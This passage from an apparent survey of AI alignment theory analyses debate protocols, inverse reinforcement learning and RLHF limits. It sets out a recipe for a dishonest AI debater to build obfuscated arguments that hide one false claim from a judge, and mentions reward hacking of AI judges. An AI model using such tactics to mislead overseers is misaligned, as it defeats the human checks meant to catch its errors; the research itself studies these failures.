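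Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so a mistake in the proof would have come to light. They were more worried by the physics questions, where the honest debater had no such explanation. As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

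The honest physics arguments also looked much like the dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of the honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims even with less than half of it expanded. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and a judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 37% sure of the conclusion.

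Their recipe for such arguments is short:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that it would support your answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might have said it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
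5. Repeat this many times.

The recipe works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, only the first claim is false, because in logic a false statement implies anything. If A is true, only the second is false. The debater can split either claim X further by picking a new statement B that is 50% likely to be true, and claiming both "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X". If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The argument therefore contains exactly one false claim, however often the debater splits. After ten rounds of splitting every claim, there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

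Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in MA. This class contains problems with polynomial-length proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time, using random choices and allowing a small chance of error. MA is a randomized version of NP, which a judge could already reach with one AI and no opponent. On this view, debate between realistic debaters might save the judge a lot of reading, but it would hardly extend the range of questions the judge could answer.

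They say they cannot see a way to tell the dishonest arguments from the honest ones, but they do not claim to have proved that no rules could help. They expect the same problem in amplification, where an AI answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, so their objection covers a whole family of schemes. They also name two kinds of argument that avoid this problem, arguments short enough for a debater to search completely and arguments that hold unless they contain many errors. Each of the two main repairs builds on one of these.

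### Two reactions from 2021

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) did not find the result very discouraging. The physics problems are counterintuitive enough to confuse people with doctorates in physics, so Ngo took the failures as weak evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments with a few weeks of practice. The debaters also could not make predictions and test them. Ngo thinks this ability allowed science to advance after thousands of years in which debate alone had produced little knowledge outside mathematics.

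Ngo also thought the researchers were asking for too much. They wanted debate to bring out everything a model knows, but even cooperative people cannot put all of their intuitions into words. Reliable access to part of a model's knowledge would still be useful. Ngo said everyone knew that debate fails on some cryptographic problems, so the question is how many of the important problems resemble them. He counted it in debate's favor that the scheme is specific and adversarial enough for people to find such failures.

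This in effect replaces the worst-case standard with an expected-case one, and the original counterexample still holds. Ngo's point about predictions is most convincing for harms that would show up in a small test, and less so if the first visible effect of a plan is the harm itself.

In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to relying on the judge. He imagines an AI that writes sentences and a person who rates each from 1 to 100. People evolved to judge arguments made by other people, and he expects their judgment to fail when an AI searches much harder for sentences that score well. He compares this to early search engines that looked for omelet recipes by counting the word "omelet", which worked until spammers filled their pages with it.

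In Yudkowsky's numerical example, a sentence's rating is the sum of its true value, with variance 1, and an independent error, with variance 10, both normally distributed around zero. If a sentence is rated 11, its expected value is only 1 and the expected error is 10. He thinks reality is worse, because a harder search also finds the places where errors are unusually large.

Ngo agreed that human judgment fails at some point. He hopes debate raises that point far enough that people can use debate to find a better method, though he says he has no strong intuition about whether it will. Another commenter suggested having judges evaluate single steps in isolation, as in a mathematical proof, where harder theorems need more steps but the steps themselves are no harder. That would answer much of Yudkowsky's objection if every argument could take this form. Judging steps in isolation would not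 help against obfuscated arguments, which work even against a judge who never misjudges a step.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the recursion. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, and the other names a step it considers wrong. In the basic version, the judge needs at most one human judgment to check that step. An honest critic can go through all the steps and find any error a dishonest debater tries to hide.

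They proved that the honest side needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. For example, people could supervise an AI that drafts contracts by reading only a few sentences of each contract, however long it is. The result also covers tasks with random steps, which the 2018 proposal had left open.

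The drawback is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, explains why it can be too long. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps with shortcuts it learned in training, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The complete argument then has a million steps. The debater could instead write the short version and expand only the step that the critic picks, for a total of about 2,000. But a dishonest debater could fill the short version with steps that neither side can check directly, one of which is wrong. The critic would again have to guess which step to pick.

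The researchers also considered letting the critic pose related subproblems in which it had secretly planted a solution. This would test whether the debater can solve the kind of problem its argument relies on. The idea works in some of their examples and fails in others.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the recursion and changed the opponent's task, so that Bob no longer has to find the error:

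1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the next claim, and they repeat the process.
5. In the last round a human judges the claim directly.

Alice gains if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is larger. In each round before the last, the rules compare Bob's new probabilities with his previous one, so he cannot simply change his answer.

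Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, knowing that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and gives the main claim no chance, since one of the ten must be false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the error among ten further subclaims, he is about one point off, so Alice gains very little from an error she cannot find herself.

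But Bob can give the same probabilities when Alice is honest and her argument needs all ten subclaims. He then calls a true main claim impossible, yet is again only ten points off on each subclaim. In protecting the judge from obfuscated arguments, the protocol therefore also makes it hard to defend true claims with fragile arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues separate two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a correct answer can win. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover cannot do well on average. The protocol needs stable arguments for completeness but not for soundness, so an unstable argument may make debate useless for a question without making the judge believe a lie.

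An argument step is *stable* if small errors in the subclaims can cause only a small error in the conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being judged wrongly when each subclaim has at most an ε chance. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the 40 would have to be wrong to produce a tie, so the step is 4-stable. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that needs every one of 100 steps is only 100-stable, so a 1% chance of error in each step gives no useful guarantee.

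Stability also affects how many debates training needs. It takes on the order of ρ to the power d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, this is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 10 billion for ρ = 100.

The main theorem in the first version of this work contained an error, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to a July 2026 version. That version corrects both the theorem and the definition of stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), had described stability as resistance to errors up to some fixed size. The corrected definition, given above, limits the damage from errors of every size. The repair still works, but its conditions changed a year after publication, so readers who rely on a theorem about debate should check which version it comes from.

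The corrected soundness result has three limitations. The limit on Bob's computation contains the factor 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody could run its procedure for constructing one, because the procedure needs the correct answers. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this last limitation with a different protocol for equally stable problems, and gives a lower bound on the resources any such protocol needs.

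### Barnes's reply

In a comment on the 2025 summary, Barnes wrote that the technical work impressed her but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

Barnes thinks the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the judge will then ignore many honest arguments too. The problem in 2020 was to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and she says the new protocol does not solve the examples she gave then.

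She sees two possible ways around the problem. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She thinks exceptions are easy to find, such as a model that learns to translate without translated examples and may know what a sentence means without having a short argument for it. The second is a protocol that could identify when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example, they could quickly tell whether a lemma about the primality test was wrong, but not which range of numbers contains a factor.

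Irving agreed. He planned more experiments with people and more data sets that probe for obfuscated arguments, since he thought most experiments after the original ones had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving but is not an author of the paper, questioned Barnes's verdict. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that such arguments threaten only completeness, and that the result should be significant news to them.

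Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the proof assumes both have the same knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would. The paper incorporates this assumption by letting Bob's strategy call on Alice's, but Irving was surprised to find no explicit statement of it in the text. He said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

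### Results with real judges

Even a perfect protocol needs judges who decide better after a debate than before it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without such an advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

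In their own experiment, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were several AI models and 507 people, divided among five versions of the experiment. About half of the people began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after a debate, for people judging alone and for three AI models that the researchers had not told to hold any particular belief.

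| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. When people heard from a single AI adviser instead of two debaters, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Groups of people who voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, did best, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

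This is only mildly encouraging for human judges. People in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their gain may be a return toward chance. They still got more than four in ten answers wrong. In her exchange with Irving, Barnes wanted experiments to aim for very reliably correct answers and considered a statistically significant gain over a baseline too low a bar. The comparison between people and AI models is also hard to interpret, because most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly and so had less room to improve.

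Three short turns leave little room for a long obfuscated argument, so the experiment is better evidence about Yudkowsky's worry than about Barnes's. Its debaters also had not been trained against these judges. Training can teach debaters a judge's weaknesses, and the evidence on its effects is also mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less likely to win high scores by exploiting an AI judge. The paper contrasts this with another 2026 study, on mathematical problems, in which answers became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a favorable result for judges rewarding answers from a model stronger than themselves.

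### Repair or retreat

In *Proofs and Refutations*, a book in the form of a classroom discussion, the philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. The class discusses Euler's theorem that in any polyhedron, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame, built from four straight pieces with slanted joints, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

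One pupil defends the theorem by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the solids that contradict it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It preserves the wording of the theorem, but nobody learns why the theorem fails for those solids, and the next counterexample may require another definition.

Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. The proof removes one face of the solid and stretches the remaining surface flat, as if it were made of rubber. This works for a cube but not for a picture frame. The proof had a hidden condition, that the surface will lie flat once a face is removed, and the class writes this condition into the theorem. The new theorem covers fewer solids, but the reader can see which ones and why. Anyone can also test a new solid against the condition without counting its corners, edges and faces.

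Monster-barring in debate would mean saying that the method works for all "debatable" questions, then calling the iceberg question undebatable because the dishonest side won. Neither of the two main repairs does this. Doubly-efficient debate failed to keep the recursion, but its condition comes from the step that went wrong. The whole argument must be written out so that the critic can find the flaw. A developer can estimate in advance whether an AI can feasibly write that much. The condition is a repair for tasks where it can, but a retreat for longer arguments, because it gives up what made the 2018 result so strong, the ability to judge an enormous argument that nobody has written out.

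The stability condition also comes from a particular step in a proof, where honest Alice catches Bob giving inconsistent probabilities. Bob could escape if small errors added up to a large one, and stability rules that out. The condition also has a meaning outside debate, since it matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity mathematicians had already studied. By Lakatos's test, it is a hidden condition made explicit. But it is harder to check than the flatness of a rubber surface, because the calculation uses the correct answers to the subclaims, which the judge in a real debate doesn't have.

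Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make a fragile argument stable by combining many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. The protocol does not test whether the evidence is independent, so a developer who relies on this method could cause harm if it is not.

A properly stated condition can still exclude the cases people cared about. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out are long and fragile, so the theorem does not guarantee that an honest debater can win with them. So far, then, the stability condition answers the 2020 counterexamples only by narrowing the claim made for debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

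Debate may still work for some of the questions the theorem excludes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims, which are often fragile, and using their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments by drawing on independent lines of evidence. If honest debaters can do that for the iceberg and train track questions, the theorem will cover those questions too.

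## Showing that every scheme in a family fails

The two main repairs to AI debate each work only under a condition. Either a debater must be able to write out the whole argument, or the argument must be stable. A builder may hope that cleverer rules would make the condition unnecessary. Ending that hope takes an impossibility result, which is a proof that every scheme in a defined family fails some requirement, given stated assumptions. Such an argument has four steps:

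1. Define the family by a property its members share. A list of known schemes will not do, because someone can always propose one that is not on it.
2. Derive the failure from that property.
3. Check that the schemes people are pursuing have the property.
4. For each assumption in the proof, work out what a builder could do without it.

The earlier proof that no line fits the three points followed these steps, and the fourth step led to the curve y = x². The last two steps are easy to neglect because the proof is complete without them, but they determine what the proof means for a research direction.

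### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues made such an argument about debate in October 2026. In their running example, an AI called Alice has done social science research and claims that one of her statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers. Each gives one sub-claim, "this paper is correct and supports the assumption", and Alice says that 66 of them are true. If her conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, leaving at most 49 true, which is less than half of the 99.

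A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims such that changing the answers to exactly those sub-claims reverses the conclusion. Any 17 of Alice's 66 sub-claims form a sensitive block. Three such blocks fit without overlapping, with 15 sub-claims left over. *Fractional block sensitivity* is the number of blocks that fit if fractions of a block also count. It is equivalent to the stability number ρ from prover-estimator debate, and here it is 66/17, or about 4.

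Formally, ρ is the solution of a linear program. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w(B) of at least zero, and the aim is to make the total weight as large as possible without using any sub-claim more than once:

ρ = the maximum of Σ w(B), where for every sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

Every such program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual puts a weight t(i) of at least zero on each sub-claim instead:

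ρ = the minimum of Σ t(i), where for every sensitive block B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

In the example, the best choice is to assign a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 sub-claims and zero to the rest. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weights sum to at least 1, and the total weight is again 66/17.

Fragile arguments have a much higher ρ. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false sub-claim would reverse the conclusion, and ρ is 50. If her conclusion depends on all 99 sub-claims, ρ is 99.

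### Catching a lie by sampling

The debate protocol built on this number has a fixed limit on ρ and a fixed number of levels, d. It runs as follows:

1. Alice states her answer to the main question.
2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If her answers do not imply the claim she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob, the second debater, solves the linear program. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses.
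4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights t(i), and it becomes the current claim.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim. Correcting all her false answers about the sub-claims would reverse her conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend it at the next level. Over d levels, the person at the end catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

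With 99 sub-claims per step and three levels, the tree of sub-claims ends in 99³ = 970,299 leaves, which are questions a person can answer directly. If every step is a majority vote with two thirds of the sub-claims claimed true, ρ is about 4, so one run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ³, or about 1 in 64. Repeating this for 191 runs, with one human judgment each, catches the lie with a probability of 95%. If every step needs all its sub-claims to be true, the probability per run can be as low as 1 in 970,299, and Bob might as well have someone check every leaf.

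Bob only needs to know how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her answers are false. Honest play is therefore each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But in prover-estimator debate, a good strategy for Bob depends on what Alice's strategy is.

### Why other rules cannot do much better

Li and colleagues then prove that no other rules could work with far fewer questions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single honest team, the *checker*. The checker sees Alice's entire tree of sub-claims, can talk with her without limit, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. Its one restriction, which defines the family, is that it must ask a human to find out whether a leaf is true.

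Suppose every step in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ, and the checker must reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε for every possible set of human answers. Then the checker must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. The table gives the numbers for 99 sub-claims per step, three levels and a 5% error rate. The first row rounds ρ up to 4.

| What each step needs | ρ | ρ³ | Fewest questions |
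|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 claimed true | about 4 | about 64 | about 58 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 claimed true | 50 | 125,000 | 112,500 |
| All 99 sub-claims | 99 | 970,299 | 873,270 |

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, Alice's main claim is true, and so are 66 of the 99 sub-claims under every true claim. In the second, her main claim is false, but she says exactly what she would have said in the first.

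She can spread the lie thinly. At the top, 17 of her 66 supporting sub-claims are false. Each of those is false because 17 of its own 66 are, and so on down to the leaves. Of the 66³ = 287,496 leaves that support her, 17³ = 4,913 are false, and they could be almost anywhere. If someone places them at random within this pattern, each question has at most a 1 in 58.5 chance of reaching one (66³/17³ ≈ 58.5).

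Until the checker queries a false leaf, it receives the same answers whether Alice's claim is true or false, so choosing queries cleverly does not help. After m queries, its chance of having found a false leaf is at most m/58.5, averaged over the possible hiding places. For at least one hiding place, the chance is no higher than this average, so the checker's probabilities of accepting the true claim and the false one differ by at most m/58.5. A checker with an error rate of ε must accept the true claim with probability at least 1 − ε and the false one with probability at most ε, so m/58.5 must be at least 1 − 2ε.

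For other kinds of argument, the proof hides the lie by picking a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights w(B) from the linear program. Each sub-claim is then in the block with probability at most 1/ρ. Repeating this at every level makes each leaf false with probability at most 1/ρᵈ.

This last step requires the leaf questions to be distinct. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 99 papers being right, but they all use the same data set and the only doubt is whether the data are genuine. The 99 leaves are then really one question, which a single answer settles. Without the requirement, a high ρ would not imply that a checker needs to ask many questions.

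### What a builder could still do

The family includes more than the debate protocols people have proposed, since the checker can follow any rules. According to Li and colleagues, all previous theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box, so those protocols have the property that the proof uses. It is less certain that a real debater has this property, because a Bob who has learned a great deal about the subject may recognize some false leaves without asking anyone, and he could lead the judge straight to one. The bound applies to lies he cannot recognize, as in an obfuscated argument.

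Each assumption leaves an opening of its own.

| Assumption | What a builder could do without it |
|---|---|
| The checker learns about leaves only by asking | Use a Bob who can recognize some false leaves himself |
| Human judgment has no known structure | Use that structure to check many answers at once |
| The leaf questions are distinct | Settle many leaves with one answer |
| Every step is at least as fragile as ρ | Find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion |
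| The checker must cope with the best-hidden lie | Accept rules that work on the lies AIs usually tell |

The bound also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, but this does not contradict the bound because the critic has to work through the argument leaf by leaf. A builder can move the work of going through 970,299 leaves from the person to the critic, but cannot eliminate it.

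Li and colleagues think the black-box assumption is the one researchers must relax to get further. They cite the theorem IP = PSPACE, where opening the black box made protocols much stronger. IP is the class of problems for which a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge by exchanging messages. The theorem implies that one prover can do what the 2018 debate proposal needed two debaters for.

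The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into algebra. "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers when 0 means false and 1 means true, but they also have values at other numbers, so the judge can test the prover's statements at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if the judge draws from a million numbers, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

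This is an imperfect precedent because the judge needs the formula. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair but can't judge a point halfway between two clauses. Li and colleagues find it implausible that the method could work for human judgment, since a designer would essentially have to "read the code" behind it. They leave open whether someone could relax the assumption in another way.

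Two partial workarounds already exist. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box, and look for added assumptions that would make a single-prover method possible.

Their first assumption is that the result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change. The prover records every question and answer and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint, which commits the prover to that record. The prover then proves that the record leads to the claimed result, and the judge checks randomly chosen entries with a human. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, 200 checks are enough, however long the record is. A prover with more than 1% false entries passes all 200 with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%,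 and repeating the protocol lowers that further. This stays within Li and colleagues' bound, because a computation that tolerates 1% errors has a ρ of at most 100.

The other assumption does lead to a scheme outside the family. If the black box computes a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs only one question, because the scheme can use the same kind of random test as the proof of IP = PSPACE. Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, so this could help check claims about a large collection of documents. Chen and colleagues do not show that human judgment has this form. Both methods also require a complete description of the computation in advance, and the paper lists as an open problem tasks that nobody knows how to do.

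### Inferring what people want from what they do

An impossibility result can also show a builder what a proposal is missing. Inverse reinforcement learning is a research direction that aims to work out people's preferences from their behavior, so that an AI can act on them. This is difficult because people often fail to do what is best for them by their own standards. An AI therefore has to infer both a *reward function*, which scores how much someone values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

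In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behavior alone cannot separate an agent's preferences from how rationally it pursues them. Suppose a woman packs a salad for lunch every day but buys cake whenever she passes a bakery. Each row below predicts exactly this behavior.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
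| Good health | Sensibly, but she gives in to temptation |
| Bad health | As the woman in the first row would, because she pursues the opposite of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best action |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She always takes the worst action |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed script |

The script ignores the reward, so it works with any reward function. For every behavior and every possible set of preferences, there is therefore a planner that produces that behavior from those preferences. Observing the person more cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

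Both rows predict the same behavior from her. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, compares them to two physical theories with identical predictions, where either can be used. But an AI that wants to help the woman would give her more salad if it believed the first row and more cake if it believed the second.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the woman's behavior is a million bits long. Adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns any pair that explains her behavior into a program that reproduces it, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The script that doesn't depend on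 what she wants is that same million-bit program plus a few bits, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The pairs in the rows where she always takes the best or the worst action are nearly as short.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair takes a single symbol. The theorem excludes such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, have short descriptions. This requirement seems fair, since anyone who designed a language around the correct pair would already have to know the pair.

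Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. They argue that it must include many details about human error, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about which behavior is rational, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgments. But simplicity fails even if the conjecture is false. Changing two signs turns the first row into the second, so the two are provably almost equally simple, and simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

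Most existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning are outside this family because they make an assumption about the planner, namely that people choose nearly rationally, with some random noise. The theorem does not refute these methods, but it shows that no amount of data could replace the assumption. Their weakness is a different one. People also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a method that assumes random noise will infer a preference from a repeated mistake.

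Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a *normative assumption*, a belief about which preferences are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. The researchers see no reason for despair and want to find the smallest set of assumptions needed to infer the rest from data.

One possible source is how a decision is made. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one very unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is betting as if he had it. Perhaps she stays in because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she wants to charm him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning might see whether she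 estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The builders in the ELK game did something similar when they stopped relying on answers alone and looked inside the reporter. But the observer still needs a reason to believe that a quantity inside Alice's head stands for "chance of winning", and her behavior can't supply that assumption either.

Spizzirri (2026) makes a broader claim from the same gap between facts and values. *The Specification Trap* argues that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a list of written principles, can keep an increasingly capable AI aligned. The family is clearly defined by *closure*, which means that the specification no longer changes in response to the system it governs. The argument combines three difficulties: behavior does not determine what people ought to want, human values conflict without a common scale, and AI changes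 the world until words such as "consent" no longer mean what they did. Spizzirri holds that known remedies for one difficulty depend on conditions that another rules out.

Spizzirri states that the argument does not prove that no closed remedy exists. It is also unclear which schemes belong to the family, since developers can retrain a model on new feedback. Spizzirri replies that new feedback still uses the old concepts, but that is a claim about how people will give feedback, and it could be wrong. The argument is a reason to doubt fixed specifications, but because it is not a proof, someone can propose a new remedy without first finding an error in it.

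### A trilemma without a derivation

The same four steps can also be used to audit claims that sound like theorems. *Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes such a claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train a language model to score well on the reward model. According to the paper's trilemma, no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, be practical to train, and withstand attacks and changing conditions all at once.

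According to the abstract, the paper proves that the cost grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of context. The body contains three definitions, an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and a formula for the cost, but no derivation that connects them. The formula also divides by n, which elsewhere in the paper is the size of the population. If n means the same thing here, the minimum cost falls as the population grows, although the paper argues that large populations make the problem harder.

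The definition of representing human values is also too weak. It requires only that the system estimate a policy's average value across the population nearly correctly. Suppose 90 people value a policy at 1 and 10 people value it at −1. The average is 0.8, so a system that estimates 0.8 fully satisfies the definition, although the policy harms a tenth of the population. The average is also easy to estimate. If values lie between −1 and 1, a standard statistical bound implies that about 74,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average for one given policy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. A proof of the trilemma would have to rely on some other source of difficulty, perhaps searching through many policies or resisting attackers.

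Sahoo and colleagues make a stronger case when they describe current practice. They report that developers collect perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from people with similar backgrounds, which keeps training cheap and the labels consistent but leaves out many points of view. However, the trilemma is a claim about which choices are possible, so evidence of what developers have chosen doesn't establish it. In their limitations section, Sahoo and colleagues refer to their "complexity sketches" and acknowledge that other approaches, including debate, may face different trade-offs.

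The paper does carry out the fourth step. A developer could aim for about 30 core values, defend against 100 realistic threats instead of every possible one, or devote the full resources required to a few critical systems. According to the paper, current systems are far from any theoretical limit. The trilemma is best read as a conjecture supported by some plausible trade-offs, and it isn't a reason to abandon RLHF.

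### A limit that one scheme nearly reaches

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit and measures how close existing methods come to it. Developers usually want a language model to earn a higher reward without drifting far from its base model, because it may lose some of its general abilities as it drifts. They measure drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. The family contains every method that keeps drift within a given bound, whatever algorithm it uses.

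The best possible model multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight on the penalty for drift, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Its average reward exceeds the base model's by exactly λ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the models, one in each direction.

Suppose the base model gives two responses with equal probability, with rewards of 0 and 1, and λ is 1. The best model gives the better response with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, so the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120, which add up to the gain of 0.231. No algorithm with a drift budget of 0.111 can gain more. Before any training, developers can estimate this limit from samples of the base model's responses and their rewards.

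Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with the limit on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful requests. In best-of-N, the model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and DPO trains the model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Best-of-N came close to the limit for every N from 1 to 10,000. The other three stayed well below it at every drift budget the researchers tested, even after an extensive search for good training settings.

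Best-of-N achieves higher rewards than PPO, GRPO and DPO for the same drift, so much of the other three's shortfall comes from those schemes and not from the family. A critic who had tested only those three might have concluded that higher rewards require more drift. A proven limit thus also keeps critics from blaming a direction for the shortfalls of its weaker schemes.

The researchers go further and suggest that reinforcement learning methods have a structural limitation, but their evidence for this is weaker. They tested two fairly small models, with one and seven billion parameters, and leave the cause of the gap to future work. Training may have used too few responses per question, or the rewards may have been badly calibrated, and they cite other work in which calibrating the rewards closed the gap. Coming near the limit with best-of-N at the largest budgets also required generating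 almost 10,000 responses to every question, which is impractical in a product and which the drift budget does not measure. If the family included only methods that also need little compute, its limit might be lower, but nobody has yet proved such a limit.

The limit also depends on the reward model, which can be wrong. If the reward model overrates a bad response by one point, the best possible model makes that response's relative probability e^(1/λ) times what it would be with the correct score. This factor is about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but leaves any error they share. A method that reaches the limit with a faulty reward model may therefore be worse for users than one that falls short of it.

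## Estimating what repeated failures say about a direction

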